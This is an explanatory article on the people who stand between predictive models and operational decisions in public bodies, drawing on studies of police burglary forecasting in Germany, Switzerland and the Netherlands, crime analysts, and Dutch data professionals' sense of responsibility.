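# Human intermediaries between algorithmic recommendations and operational decisions in public bodies

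## Who stands between a model's output and the people who act on it

Police forces, welfare offices and border agencies use statistical models to suggest where to send a patrol, which family to visit or which traveller to question. The model's output often goes first to someone in an office, who decides what to pass on, adds or removes information, and turns the result into an instruction for colleagues. This person is an intermediary, meaning someone who receives a model's output and passes on an instruction, selection or advice that others act on. A recommendation is any model output meant to guide action, such as a risk score, a map of predicted crime, a ranked list or a face match. An operational decision commits staff or state power to a place, person or case, for example through a patrol, a stop, a home visit or an investigation.

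In policing, researchers have followed the whole route from a model's output to the people who act on it. Place-based predictive policing rests on the finding that crime clusters in certain places, so past records give some guide to where the next offence will happen. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson dated the idea of using algorithms to forecast these hot spots to around 2009. Ferguson said that many of the first programmes have since ended or changed, but that predictive analytics are now part of the everyday systems police use.

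A forecast can't prevent crime unless someone acts on it. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe told the same workshop that predictive policing consists of a prediction and a police response, and that the response is the more essential part. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned small city zones to one of four conditions: officers were told about the forecast, a marked car went to the area, an unmarked car went to the area, or policing carried on as usual. Property crime was 31% lower in the zones with marked cars, and violent crime did not differ. The drop came to about three crimes over three months in three patrolled grids, too few to say much about crime reduction. But the experiment varied the police response independently of the forecast, and the intermediary works at this response stage.

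### From a burglary record to a patrol car

Egbert and Leese (2021), in *Criminal Futures*, studied 11 police departments in Germany and Switzerland between 2016 and 2019 through 62 interviews and by shadowing crime analysts. Six of the departments had at some point used PRECOBS, a commercial program that forecasts domestic burglary. It relies on near-repeat theory, which holds that a professional burglar who has found a promising neighbourhood tends to strike there again within days and then move on.

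Early in the book, an officer at a Swiss police station loads the weekend's burglaries into a notebook computer on a Monday morning in the summer of 2016. The officer runs the prediction software PRECOBS and gets a set of alerts, each marking an area where another burglary is more likely over the next 72 hours. The officer checks every alert against the underlying records and discards one because the break-in behind it looks like a one-off caused by relationship troubles. The officer then writes a short memo for each remaining alert, with a map and suggested measures, and forwards it to central planning. Planning sends the memos to local stations, and patrols pay extra attention to the marked areas.

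Other people had shaped those alerts before Monday. PRECOBS uses a few facts about each burglary: the time, the method, what the burglar took, the type of housing, and the address with its coordinates. Whoever recorded the burglary may have left one of these blank, or filed a theft of bicycles from a cellar as a burglary of the flat it belongs to. Better information usually arrives during the investigation, but by then the forecast may be out of date. The software's developers chose which features of a burglary trigger an alert and which "anti-triggers" block one. The operator's screen shows triggers in blue, anti-triggers in magenta and missing values in yellow.

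The operator is the intermediary in this chain and can do much more than accept or reject alerts. Operators reject alerts based on knowledge that the software lacks. One gave the examples of an alert for a flat that had stood empty for four weeks, where the intruder may only have wanted a place to sleep, and a burglary in which the thief took only a PlayStation. The operator can also redraw the program's standard 400-metre circle along streets or railway lines, crop a motorway out of the map, and recommend uniformed or plain-clothes patrols at particular hours. Some senior operators also changed the program's settings. One tightened the criteria when alerts piled up and loosened them when little was going on. Another once had twenty active alerts, far more than patrols could cover, and admitted to choosing among them at random.

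Managers in the planning unit then decide whether to assign any staff to the alert. The same staff also have to cover traffic accidents, major events and emergency calls. At the local station, the shift supervisor presents the area at the briefing and hands out a map, which in most departments keeps almost none of the memo's detail. Patrol officers who reached a marked area described driving more slowly, turning the radio down, or getting out to walk around for a quarter of an hour. On a busy shift they might never get there, and one officer said that in case of doubt PRECOBS had a lower priority. Departments had almost no means of tracking where patrols went, so patrols could fail to act on an alert without anyone earlier in the process knowing.

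### Who holds which job

The case involves four jobs. The builder designs the model and its criteria, the intermediary turns the model's output into something colleagues can use, the manager authorises action and assigns staff, and the officer on the street carries out the action. One person may hold two of these jobs. In one department, the chief evaluated incoming alerts and then either recommended measures or left the decision to local supervisors, and so was both intermediary and manager. An operator who resets the criteria for an alert does a small part of the builder's work.

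Another common way to group officials is by how they deal with cases. Street-level officials meet the public, screen-level officials handle cases through a computer, and system-level officials design the systems that sort cases. Intermediaries usually work at screen level. Officials at all three levels have some discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful courses of action. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and it starts with identifying who used that discretion. Identifying that person is also a problem for legal tests of human involvement.

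Intermediaries can depart from a model's recommendation by override or by substitution, which are easy to confuse. An override is a recorded decision not to follow the recommendation. The Swiss officer who rejected the relationship case made an override if the rejection was recorded. Substitution means replacing the recommendation with the intermediary's own judgement before it reaches the person who acts. One police respondent came close to this when telling Egbert and Leese that two or three burglaries in a row in a wealthy old neighbourhood meant more would follow within days, whether or not they formally counted as near repeats. Auditors can count overrides, but a substitution may look just like a forecast to the patrol that receives it. When an operator tightens the criteria, there is no record of the alerts that would otherwise have appeared.

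Agreement with the model is also hard to interpret. It may reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or selective adherence, the tendency to follow that advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Some of the departments reported that operators accepted about half of the alerts, others up to 80%. A high rate could mean that the alerts were good or that operators deferred to the software, but operators also hinted more than once in interviews that accepting a doubtful alert was safer than having to justify a rejection after another burglary. Senior officers assured them that they were free to reject alerts, but official documentation reserved rejection for cases where the operator's extra knowledge clearly contradicted the system. The patrol goes out even if an operator accepts an alert for fear of blame, but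 automation bias seems the wrong name for this because the operator may not trust the machine at all.

### The chain of translation

Egbert and Leese call the route from data to patrol a chain of translation. They take the idea from the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who studied how a plan made in one place gets people elsewhere to act. Latour argued that a message moves only when people pick it up. Each person along the way will usually reshape it, and may drop it. Much of the book is therefore about the gaps between police units, where the forecast has to pass by email, memo or briefing between people with different concerns.

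The reshaping depends on what the next reader needs. The operator works with data points and coloured warnings, whereas a planner wants to know the hours and the kind of patrol, and a patrol officer wants to see the area at a glance. Small design choices can affect how officers respond to a map. PRECOBS can overlay the map with coloured tiles showing past burglary levels, and some departments concluded that the tiles influenced patrols too strongly, because officers went to the red ones and neglected the yellow and green. In another case, officers joked about a map because it included a stretch of river for them to patrol.

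Uncertainty tends to be left out as an alert passes from the operator to the patrol. The memo does not mention the quality of the data or how confident the operator felt, and the patrol's handout leaves out still more. A somewhat raised chance of burglary reaches patrol officers as a marked area on a map, and Egbert and Leese argue that officers can hardly contest it in that form. The alert therefore looks most certain when it reaches the patrol, where it is hardest to check whether it is carried out. It also becomes less likely to be acted on, since planners may have no staff and patrols may have no time.

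These findings may not apply to other settings. The fieldwork shows, with many examples, that people can alter or stop the message at every link, but apart from the acceptance rates it gives little indication of how often they do. It also concerns burglary forecasts from a fairly simple program. A face match or a welfare score may pass through only one person, whereas a burglary alert passes through four.

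### Crime analysts before predictive models

People did much of this work before anyone had a predictive model. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought prone to crime, with their own biases and without much transparency. A senior officer interviewed by Egbert and Leese remembered colleagues in the late 1990s coming in at four in the morning to stick pins in a wall map.

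Crime analysts are the closest forerunners of today's intermediaries. For *Crime analysis and cognitive effects*, Sanders and Condon (2017) interviewed 42 analysts in eight Canadian police services. The analysts used incident reports and "street checks", which are patrol officers' notes about people or activity they find suspicious. From these they produced weekly reports, bulletins and maps that suggested where to patrol. Managers set the priorities, and managers and officers decided how to address them.

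Many of the analysts had less say than an adviser would, and supervisors often dictated the product. One analyst complained that officers handed over a problem and asked analysts to verify it, which reduced them to "query clerks". Some of the analysts were police officers who had ended up in the job after an injury or trouble at work, and one called it the "penalty box". Analysts still used a lot of judgement when they extracted information from narrative reports, built their own databases to get round records systems that could not connect people with incidents, and decided what belonged on the map. Once the map existed, this work was no longer visible. One analyst said that the analysis had "taken the subjectivity out of it", and a police chief described such reports as "our grounds to be working in the neighbourhood". Sanders and Condon conclude that the products mostly confirmed what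 the police already believed, because they came from records of what the police already did. The accounts of overbearing supervisors come only from the analysts, and supervisors might describe the relationship differently. Still, these accounts suggest that the person who makes the map may not decide what it is for.

Predictive software changed the analyst's job from producing findings to checking the software's. Egbert and Leese describe the work of a PRECOBS operator as a mixture of supervision, research and quality control. The operator can look up which criteria set off a PRECOBS alert, but a learning algorithm derives its own rules from large amounts of data, and the person reading its output may have no way to find out why it marked one street and not the next. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes Dutch intelligence officers in this position, who had to explain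 to police managers the output of the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), the Dutch police's model for predicting where and when certain crimes will occur. Patrol officers could seldom see how an analyst had arrived at a map, and now the analyst may not be able to see it either. The analyst can check the input data and compare the forecast with local knowledge, but an analyst who disagrees with the model has little evidence to show which of them is wrong.

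### Three readings of the role

The intermediary may be a safeguard, a decision-maker or a formality. The official view is usually that intermediaries are safeguards who catch errors the model cannot detect, as the Swiss officer did with the relationship case. But the operator who picked at random from twenty alerts was deciding which neighbourhoods got a patrol, and the patrols could not have known this from their maps, which suggests an unacknowledged decision-maker. Other operators accepted doubtful alerts to protect themselves, which suggests a formality, someone who passes on nearly everything and takes the blame when something goes wrong. All of these examples come from the same fieldwork, so each reading may hold in some offices, or for one person on different days. To tell them apart, one has to ask what would happen without the intermediary. If more bad recommendations reached staff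 on the street, the intermediary was a safeguard. If staff went to quite different places, for better or worse, the intermediary had been choosing where they went. If the same patrols went out as before, the job was a formality.

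## Setting up the role and dividing authority

A public body makes choices before the first recommendation arrives that partly determine whether an intermediary becomes a safeguard, a decision-maker or a formality. Managers decide where the person works, what the person may change, and how much training and time the person gets. The model's builders choose the data, the variables and the alert cut-off, which limits what the intermediary can see.

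### Options for the role

A central post needs only a few trained people, who can apply one standard across the whole organisation and notice a series of offences that crosses district boundaries. Staff at a local post know the streets and can explain a recommendation in person to the supervisor who has to act on it. But local posts may develop different habits, which makes their work harder to audit. The Dutch police chose the local option for CAS. According to the system's official public description, the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025), staff at each police team's "information hub" combined CAS output with other police information to advise on deployment.

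Managers also have to decide what the person may do with a recommendation. There are roughly five possible powers, and one person may hold several of them.

| Power | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the recommendation on unchanged | It is fast and consistent, and any error clearly comes from the model | The person can't stop a recommendation they know to be wrong |
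| Filter out some recommendations | The person may know things that the model has no data on | The person never sees the cases the model missed |
| Add information | Colleagues get context, such as the hours when a patrol makes sense | Colleagues may not know which part came from the model |
| Replace the recommendation | The person can respond when the model is plainly out of date | Without a record, nobody can compare the two versions |
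| Advise a manager who decides | The decision stays with someone who commands staff | A busy manager may approve whatever arrives |

Each power can have its own conditions. An analyst might be allowed to remove alerts but need a supervisor's agreement to add an area the model did not mark, because an addition sends officers somewhere on one person's judgement. The operators in *Criminal Futures* could filter, add and advise, and the few who changed the program's settings came close to replacing its forecasts as well.

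Deciding what to show the intermediary is partly a trade-off between speed and the ability to object. A score alone is quick to read but gives the intermediary no reasons to assess. Reasons and warnings about data quality let the intermediary check the recommendation, but they take longer to read, and a plausible explanation may make a bad forecast more convincing. A police force that buys forecasting software its analysts can't interpret therefore also limits their role in checking forecasts. Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt (2022), in *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden*, divide such software into two types by how well users can understand it, and examine what each type means for a force's rules, channels of communication and staff.

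The intermediary's rank matters because rejecting a recommendation can be risky. A senior officer can reject one without much fear of the consequences, but has less time to study the case. A junior analyst may have the time and technical skill to do so but still give way, as many of the Canadian analysts did when supervisors dictated their maps.

Contact with the model's builders lets users report errors and learn what the model leaves out. This is easier when the builders work in the same organisation. In *CAS*, a presentation about the Dutch system, Willems introduced himself as a former data-mining consultant who had joined the Amsterdam police in 2012. The builders may need the contact just as much. Donatz-Fest, who studies algorithms in the Dutch police, says in Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* that data scientists typically have little or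 no experience of front-line work and do not always know how to interpret certain data. However, an analyst who has helped shape a model may be slower to doubt it.

### Similar software in Berlin and Amsterdam

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared the Berlin and Amsterdam police forces, which set up the role very differently. They chose these two because their software was similar but their organisations were not. They interviewed people at several levels of each force and read policy documents. They analysed the interviews using an approach from the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology through how people use it in practice. They looked at what people could do with the system, what they thought they should do with it, and what they knew and assumed about it.

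Berlin's system, KrimPro, forecasts burglary. According to Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, a French summary of the comparison, KrimPro divides the city into 4,500 squares of 400 by 400 metres and calculates a risk score for each one every day. A square rated high-risk keeps that status for three days. A central office sent colour-coded maps to local stations as PDF files. Staff there had no training in the system and regarded it as a black box, and respondents reported strong pressure to follow its advice. *The algocracy* (Lorenz, 2019), an earlier study of the same police force, found that the force promoted the use of this advice through rewards and the hierarchy. The officers who planned operations still formally made the decisions.

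In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists worked with CAS directly, while most of the force never saw it. The specialists could choose which types of crime to show on a map that marked slight, moderate and large increases in probability in yellow, orange and red. They used the map for weekly advisory reports and daily briefings. The force wanted them to use CAS and to add their own knowledge to its results. It monitored how they used the system, but not to make them follow the forecasts. Most respondents thought CAS could help them in their work, although a minority of the specialists saw no added value in it.

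Meijer and colleagues call the Berlin pattern an "algorithmic cage", in which the system strengthens hierarchical control, and the Amsterdam pattern an "algorithmic colleague", in which it supports professional judgement. They attribute the difference to administrative culture and social norms, not to the technology. Each force used the software in a way that reinforced its existing organisation. The Berlin police justified themselves as a rational organisation, and using an algorithm supported that claim. The Amsterdam force based its legitimacy on the quality of its professionals' work, and the algorithm gave those professionals another tool.

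Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, contrast a professional bureaucracy, where managers rely on trained people to exercise judgement, with an algocracy, where automated advice takes over part of that judgement. In Berlin, they found that KrimPro shaped officers' assessments and centralised control over complex police work. This makes the lack of training in Berlin look less like an oversight, because there is less reason to pay for training if every station gets the same map and everyone is supposed to follow it. Yet Lorenz also argued that work under an algocracy needs more analytical and reflective skill, and the Berlin stations had no training to develop it.

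Amsterdam is good evidence that predictive software does not have to produce a cage. The comparison with Berlin is weaker evidence about what causes one, because the two forces differed in several ways at once. Berlin had a central office, a fixed map and untrained recipients, while Amsterdam had specialists with a map they could adjust. Culture may explain why each force made the choices it did, but a Berlin station with trained staff and an adjustable map might have felt much less pressure. Interviews are also better at establishing that officers felt pressure than at measuring how often they gave in to it. A colleague is not always preferable to a cage, since professional judgement can let in an analyst's prejudices, while a rule that everyone follows at least treats districts alike.

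### What the builders have already settled

Even an Amsterdam specialist with plenty of freedom started from a map that other people had designed. For each small square of the city, CAS used the number of recent incidents of a given crime and the number of known suspects of that crime living nearby. A street could therefore look riskier partly because known suspects lived nearby. In the Algorithm Register, the police list the dependence on citizens' reports as a disadvantage, because a place without reports may still need officers.

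The Dutch justice minister told parliament that, up to and including 2022, the model also used neighbourhood figures on income, population and socio-economic status (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). The minister added that the police had adjusted the algorithm several times over ten years, partly because others had raised concerns. A specialist could ignore a red square, but the map did not show which squares would have been red with different variables.

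Thresholds affect the intermediary most directly because they determine the workload. In a hypothetical welfare office, a model scores 10,000 benefit claims a month from 0 to 100 for the risk of an error, and 300 of those claims actually contain one. A single caseworker has 120 hours a month to review every claim at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Claims the caseworker sees | Claims among them with an error | Time per claim | Errors the caseworker never sees |
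|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 60 | 36 minutes | 240 |
| 70 | 600 | 120 | 12 minutes | 180 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 180 | about 5 minutes | 120 |

The model, the claims and the caseworker are the same in every row. At a threshold of 80, there is time to telephone the claimant, but four out of five errors never reach the caseworker. At 60, the caseworker receives most of the errors, along with 1,320 correct claims, and five minutes on each may be too short to tell them apart. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 therefore triples the number of errors the caseworker receives but could still reduce the number found. It also raises the number of people under suspicion from 200 to 1,500. If the caseworker then starts to agree with nearly every alert, an auditor might blame automation bias when the cause is the workload.

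The colours on a crime map also depend on thresholds. Someone has to decide where yellow ends and orange begins, and two squares with almost the same probability can fall on different sides of that line. A reader who sees them in different colours may send a patrol to only one square.

### Does discretion move to the designers?

*Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) starts from a general argument that Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis made in 2002. In a traditional bureaucracy, street-level officials decide how to apply or bend the rules in a particular case. Bovens and Zouridis argued that information technology was replacing this with a "system-level bureaucracy", in which contact with citizens shrinks to little more than a help desk, officials make fewer decisions case by case, and discretion moves to the people who develop and maintain the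 systems. These people work far from the public but influence what happens to it, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account.

The welfare example shows why the argument is plausible. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 puts another 1,300 claimants under review each month, and the caseworker has time to phone only about 200. But new discretion in one place does not necessarily reduce discretion elsewhere. Fest and colleagues point out that the Dutch police had no system that made decisions without human control, and that officers on the street still used their own expertise to evaluate algorithmic advice. Some of the force's algorithms, such as one that monitors employees' use of IT, did not affect street-level discretion.

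Design choices may also not last once a system is in daily use. In *Values?*, Donatz-Fest (2025) followed the use of MONOcam, a camera system that the Dutch police use to detect drivers holding phones. She found that designers tend to assume an ideal world, and that the people who use a system renegotiate the values built into it. The police improved MONOcam in response to her findings. So designers do have discretion, but their choices don't settle everything in advance.

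### Data professionals in the Dutch police

Fest and colleagues (the first author now publishes as Donatz-Fest) looked for this discretion among people who work with data and algorithms inside the Dutch police. They interviewed 21 of them for about an hour each and observed four online meetings of the force's data science community. Most interviewees were new to the job and had degrees in fields such as artificial intelligence or mathematics, but no operational experience of policing. All of them would at some point have to decide when a system is good enough to enter a pilot or regular use, and the analysis centred on that decision.

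The data professionals had a great deal of freedom in their work. At least nine described projects that lacked clear goals, requirements or deadlines. One man said that managers had trouble explaining what they wanted, so the data professionals made suggestions and the managers generally agreed. Privacy officers and lawyers were available, but nobody had to consult them, and none of the interviewees recalled checking an interpretation of the rules with them before building it into a system.

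The decision often had no fixed standard either. Twelve interviewees conceded that in most cases they had no benchmark or target value for a system's quality. The man who had described the managers also described a dashboard that had to turn green before a machine learning application could go live. If the accuracy was too low, the team labelled more data. When the interviewer asked how they had decided what counted as green, he said that such standards are things "data scientists just kinda make up". Another interviewee talked about giving a model features that signal when someone's behaviour is improving. That choice affects whether people can recover from a bad record, but the interviewee saw it as a matter of quality, not ethics, until the interviewer suggested it might be both.

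So far the study supports Bovens and Zouridis. But the interviewees did not feel a responsibility for particular decisions that matched their discretion. They cared about public values, and several said they had learned from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithmic system falsely flagged parents for fraud. Yet when they talked about their own systems, they often argued that responsibility lay elsewhere, which Fest and colleagues call distancing.

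About half felt far removed from citizens, because they did not handle data about individuals or only made existing work more efficient. The man with the dashboard remarked that "no one gets shot" because of what he puts at the top of a list. He then admitted that it does more or less happen that way, since the model determines what the user sees and therefore pursues. The most common argument, which 85% of the interviewees made, was that others in a complex organisation could catch a mistake, since managers take some of the decisions, colleagues review the code and a human has the final say. Twelve said they weren't responsible for the errors of an experimental system as long as they had made clear it was an experiment. Some also postponed the question of values because the system was far from finished or time was short.

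Expecting someone else to catch the mistakes places a heavy burden on the intermediary. In Berlin, the people in a position to catch them had no training, could not see how the system worked and felt pressure to follow it. The Dutch data professionals' own test of quality does little to reveal such mistakes. Of the 18 who discussed the matter, 15 said user satisfaction was the most important factor in assessing their work. The users are often detectives and analysts, who can be satisfied with a map that saves time even if it marks the wrong streets. A builder may therefore treat an analyst's satisfaction as a sign that the system is good enough, while relying on the same analyst to discover what is wrong with it.

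Fest and colleagues are not entirely consistent. They write that data professionals use discretion, but also that they do not use it when deciding whether a system is good enough. These claims could both be true of the dashboard team, which chose a level of accuracy, though there is no sign that it weighed how many errors the police and the public should have to accept.

The sample limits what we can conclude about intermediaries from this study. Three-quarters of the interviewees worked at least partly on tools for further data science, such as software that turns speech into searchable text, so their feeling of distance from citizens may often have been accurate. All of them worked for one large force that develops many of its own systems and has publicly committed to ethics. Staff at a commercial supplier might behave quite differently. A single round of research also cannot show that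 discretion has moved from officers and analysts to designers, because officers and analysts may have kept all of theirs while designers gained some. The better-supported conclusion is that designers have considerable discretion and that nobody had clearly told them what they were responsible for. Fest and colleagues attribute the distancing to the newness of the job and the lack of explicit agreements, and do not blame the individuals.

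### How the Dutch police organise responsibility

The obvious remedy is to write those agreements down. In *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization*, Donatz-Fest (2026) calls this the "bureaucratic response", in which an organisation responds to a new problem by creating rules, procedures and positions. She concludes from material gathered within the Dutch police that this response can help and hinder the responsible use of algorithms.

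Earlier studies suggest how a new ethics officer might be a hindrance. In the 2023 interviews, nearly everyone knew and approved of the force's Quality Framework for Big Data, which lists the relevant public values, but they did not use such tools regularly. Fest, Wieringa and Wagner (2022) had already found a wide gap between governance rules and everyday practice among data professionals in Dutch municipalities and the police. The rules influenced these professionals' decisions only subtly, and the study recommended spreading basic knowledge of law and ethics beyond specialists. An ethics officer could make matters worse by giving data professionals one more person to rely on to catch their mistakes.

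The end of CAS shows that the bureaucratic response can produce a result, though in this case a late one. When a member of parliament asked whether the system had lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success, the minister replied that the effects of prevention are hard to measure and that the exact operational value of CAS had been unclear. About eighteen months earlier, the police had begun to tighten their governance of AI, with continuing legal, technical and ethical checks on their algorithms. The criteria for CAS fell short of current standards, and the police decided that fixing the shortcomings was not worth the effort. They began to phase the system out in December 2025, ten years after its introduction. During those years, intelligence staff had to judge the worth of forecasts whose value the police had not established.

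Donatz-Fest proposes that organisations keep their rules and procedures but also invest in practical short-term solutions and lasting structural change. In her dissertation, *Cop, Code, and Conduct* (2025), she argues that people throughout an organisation influence how an algorithm works in practice and must therefore share responsibility for it. Shared responsibility can easily become vague in the way the data professionals described, unless each person's part is specific.

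In the hypothetical welfare office, a rule could name the manager who must approve any change to the threshold and require a written reason. As a short-term fix, the office could tell the caseworker on the day of the change how many more claims to expect, and let the caseworker report when there is no longer time to check them properly. For a structural change, the office might have the builders spend a few days a month reviewing claims with the caseworker, including a sample from below the threshold, which the caseworker would otherwise never see.

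## Screening predictions and matches before police act on them

Intermediaries usually screen a recommendation first. They check whether it is plausible, then accept it, reject it, or add something the model did not produce. The check is useful only if they can learn something the model did not use and have time to do so. In police forces, screening ranges from an analyst spending hours on one burglary to an officer comparing two faces while a pedestrian walks past.

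### From a burglary to an alert in Baden-Württemberg

Screening in the PRECOBS pilot in Baden-Württemberg, a state in southern Germany, is unusually well documented. Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe began using the burglary forecasts at the end of October 2015, and a Max Planck Institute evaluated the first six months. Gerstner (2017) is the full evaluation, in German, and *Predictive Policing in the Context of Residential Burglary* (Gerstner 2018) presents the main findings in English.

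Besides choosing the triggers and anti-triggers, the software's developer looked for neighbourhoods where near repeats had been common, tested the program there on old data, and activated only the areas where the predictions had done well. During the pilot, PRECOBS imported new police records three times a day. If a new burglary had the right features and lay in an activated area, the program automatically produced a prediction.

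PRECOBS applied fixed if-then rules, which changed only when someone reconfigured the program, normally between summer and winter. Gerstner remarks that officers would reach similar conclusions from experience, but more slowly.

The same operators also handled two other kinds of prediction, "early" alerts and alerts they created themselves. An early alert meant that a burglary met some of the criteria but the police record was still incomplete. The operator could accept it, reject it, or wait for the next import. The program could not issue predictions in the 500-metre fringe around each activated area, but it listed the burglaries there and any criteria they matched. An operator who thought one of them might start a series could write an alert by hand. Operators could also create alerts for places outside the activated areas and their fringes, but they did so only four times.

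When operators accepted a prediction, they emailed the local police station a PDF with a map showing a 500-metre circle around the burglary, details of the break-in and the best hours for patrols. The alert applied for seven days from the burglary. Alerts that operators created themselves took the same form as automatic ones and led to the same response.

### What the acceptance rate counts

Over the six months, operators accepted 183 of 206 predictions, or 89%. This rate does not show how often they agreed with the software, because they had created 93 of the 206 predictions themselves. The evaluation's tables make it possible to separate the two groups.

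| Origin of the prediction | Number | Sent to police stations | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 74 | 64 | 86% |
| Early, from an incomplete record | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| Created by an operator | 93 | 89 | 96% |
| All | 206 | 183 | 89% |

Excluding their own alerts, operators accepted 94 of the software's 113 predictions (83%) and rejected about one in six. The headline figure, which includes those alerts, implies a rejection rate of one in nine.

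The correction matters more for understanding who was deciding. People initiated almost half of the alerts that reached police stations, including 71 of the 111 in Stuttgart. Stuttgart's operators initiated alerts themselves more often than Karlsruhe's, but an auditor who saw only the overall acceptance rates, 93% in Stuttgart and 83% in Karlsruhe, might conclude that they deferred more to the software.

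It isn't clear why the two forces differed so much. Gerstner suggests that Stuttgart's operators may have felt more confident because they covered a less varied area. More of Stuttgart's burglaries also fell in the fringe, 40% compared with 22% for the Karlsruhe force. But in Pforzheim, a city covered by the Karlsruhe force, the share was 53%, so geography can hardly be the whole explanation.

Even with the corrected rate, we cannot judge whether the operators were right. We would need to compare how often another burglary followed the 19 software predictions they rejected with how often one followed those they let through.

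### How operators judged an alert

The operators in Baden-Württemberg were well placed to check the software because they had already worked as burglary analysts and had some time to do it. Half of the alerts went out within two hours of the data import, and a quarter took more than seven hours. The median alert went out 20 hours after the first burglary. When another burglary followed, the median gap between the two was about 50 hours, so an operator could spend an hour on a doubtful case without making the alert useless.

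*Criminal Futures* reproduces a checklist that one police department gave its operators. The checklist covered whether the burglar had entered the living area or only a cellar or garage, how recent the burglary was, and whether it could have been an inside job. It also covered whether anyone had seen the burglar and whether the police might already have made an arrest. A human check can help with this last item because a colleague may know about an arrest before anyone has entered it in the database.

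The checklist also helped operators defend a rejection. Several could explain their doubts only as a gut feeling, which is a weak argument against a calculation. Another department dealt with this by making operators discuss every alert with a second team member. They had to justify passing an alert on as well as rejecting it, so passing everything on was no longer the easy option.

Staff still made these decisions differently. One operator would not send out an alert if a witness had seen the burglar, because the burglar had probably noticed and would stay away. An analyst in another interview accepted that reasoning but sent such alerts anyway if there was a known series nearby, and said, "We don't have formal criteria for that". Both positions are reasonable, but they mean that whether a burglary led to a patrol could depend on the district.

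Good access to information doesn't remove officers' fear of being blamed for ignoring a score. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in an English force that scores suspects and convicted offenders. The score multiplies a person's risk of reoffending by a measure of the harm their offences caused. Officers could see both parts of the score, a spreadsheet explaining the risk calculation and the person's case files. They questioned the scores and weighed them against other priorities, but still feared having to answer for not using a score if something happened later. Most of the seven were early or heavy users of the system, so colleagues who liked it less may have questioned the scores more or looked at them less.

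### Were the operators' own alerts any good?

Baden-Württemberg ran a second pilot from August 2017 to June 2018, and this time the evaluation included an experiment. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, report that operators had by then become the main source of alerts, creating 209 of the 273 they accepted. During the winter, accepted alerts were randomly assigned to be sent to police stations or withheld, with 95 sent and 76 withheld.

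No special patrols followed the withheld alerts, so they give some idea of whether the software or the operators predicted better. Another burglary occurred within the circle after about one in three of the withheld automatic alerts, but after only about one in six of those that operators had created in the fringe. The comparison covers only 18 automatic alerts and 56 operator alerts, and patrols often increase a little after any burglary, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

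The effect of sending an alert also differed between automatic and operators' alerts. With automatic alerts, 82% of the circles had no further burglary when the station received the alert, compared with 67% when it did not. With operators' alerts, 73% had no further burglary when the station received the alert, compared with 84% when it did not. Neither difference was statistically significant on this measure. Patrols seem unlikely to increase burglary, so chance may well explain the second result.

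Gerstner and Dohse estimated that sending an alert prevented about 0.3 burglaries on average, and about 0.5 if the alert was automatic. These estimates adjust for the increase in patrols, among other factors. Because patrols are the main way an alert could prevent burglaries, the estimates are hard to interpret as the full effect of sending one. Gerstner and Dohse are fairly certain that automatic alerts were more useful than the operators' own. They question whether the many operator alerts in Stuttgart were worth the effort, which averaged 79 staff hours per alert.

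The experiment provides evidence about adding alerts, but it can't show whether operators were good at rejecting the software's mistaken predictions, because the random draw included only predictions they had accepted. An analyst who forecasts poorly might still know that a particular burglary was really a family quarrel.

Operators had a reason to write alerts besides the accuracy of the predictions. They told the evaluators that patrol officers took an analyst's instructions more seriously when a PRECOBS alert backed them. In Stuttgart, there had been arguments about whether a patrol was necessary, and the word "alarm" was more persuasive than saying that a lot was going on somewhere. An operator who was worried about a street could therefore get more attention for it by presenting the concern as an alert, which comes close to substituting the operator's judgment for the software's prediction.

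### Ignored advice on online fraud

Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) spent 45 hours observing Dutch police staff who assess reports of online fraud, and carried out 12 interviews. The staff found the algorithm helpful for administrative work because it gave them structured data and more time for cases that needed careful judgement. But they ignored its advice on the assessment itself and relied on their professional judgement.

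An acceptance rate would not show how carefully staff in such an office checked the advice. It might be high only because most reports are easy, and a low rate might look like careful checking when staff had ignored the advice.

Soares and colleagues conclude that more research should go into making an algorithm's advice convincing to staff as well as accurate. This is sensible if the algorithm recognises fraud better than the staff do. If it is worse, or better only at some kinds of fraud, making its advice more convincing would do harm. A police force would have to compare the algorithm's advice and the staff's judgements with the outcomes of investigations before deciding whether to change the software or let staff keep working as they do.

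### Checking pictures of drivers

Officers using the phone-detection camera MONOcam cannot ignore its software, because it selects the photographs in which they look for offences. Donatz-Fest spent more than 120 hours with 10 of the 11 traffic teams that use the camera. When the software flags a possible phone, an officer sees photographs of the driver and the number plate, along with the software's reading of the plate. If the officer confirms the hit, a colleague checks it again, and the driver gets a fine only if both agree.

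Almost every officer repeated some version of the motto "when in doubt, throw it out", but they applied it differently. Some were very strict, while others accepted photographs in which the phone could just as well have been a pen. A manual in the software listed criteria, such as how many sections of a finger should be visible, but left much open to interpretation. Only one person in each team had received formal training, and the others learned from that person. In one case, an experienced officer considered the driver's posture and gaze sufficient, but a newer colleague could barely see a finger, and they deleted the photograph.

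The same officers were less careful with number plates. One noticed that the software had misread a plate, then realised he had not checked any of the others. He went back through them and found them all correct. "That really makes you lazy," he said, and joked that it was good the camera sometimes made mistakes. Frequent false phone hits did keep officers alert (in the rain, the software sometimes mistook windscreen wipers for phones). But they hardly ever saw a wrong plate, although an unnoticed one could send the fine to someone else.

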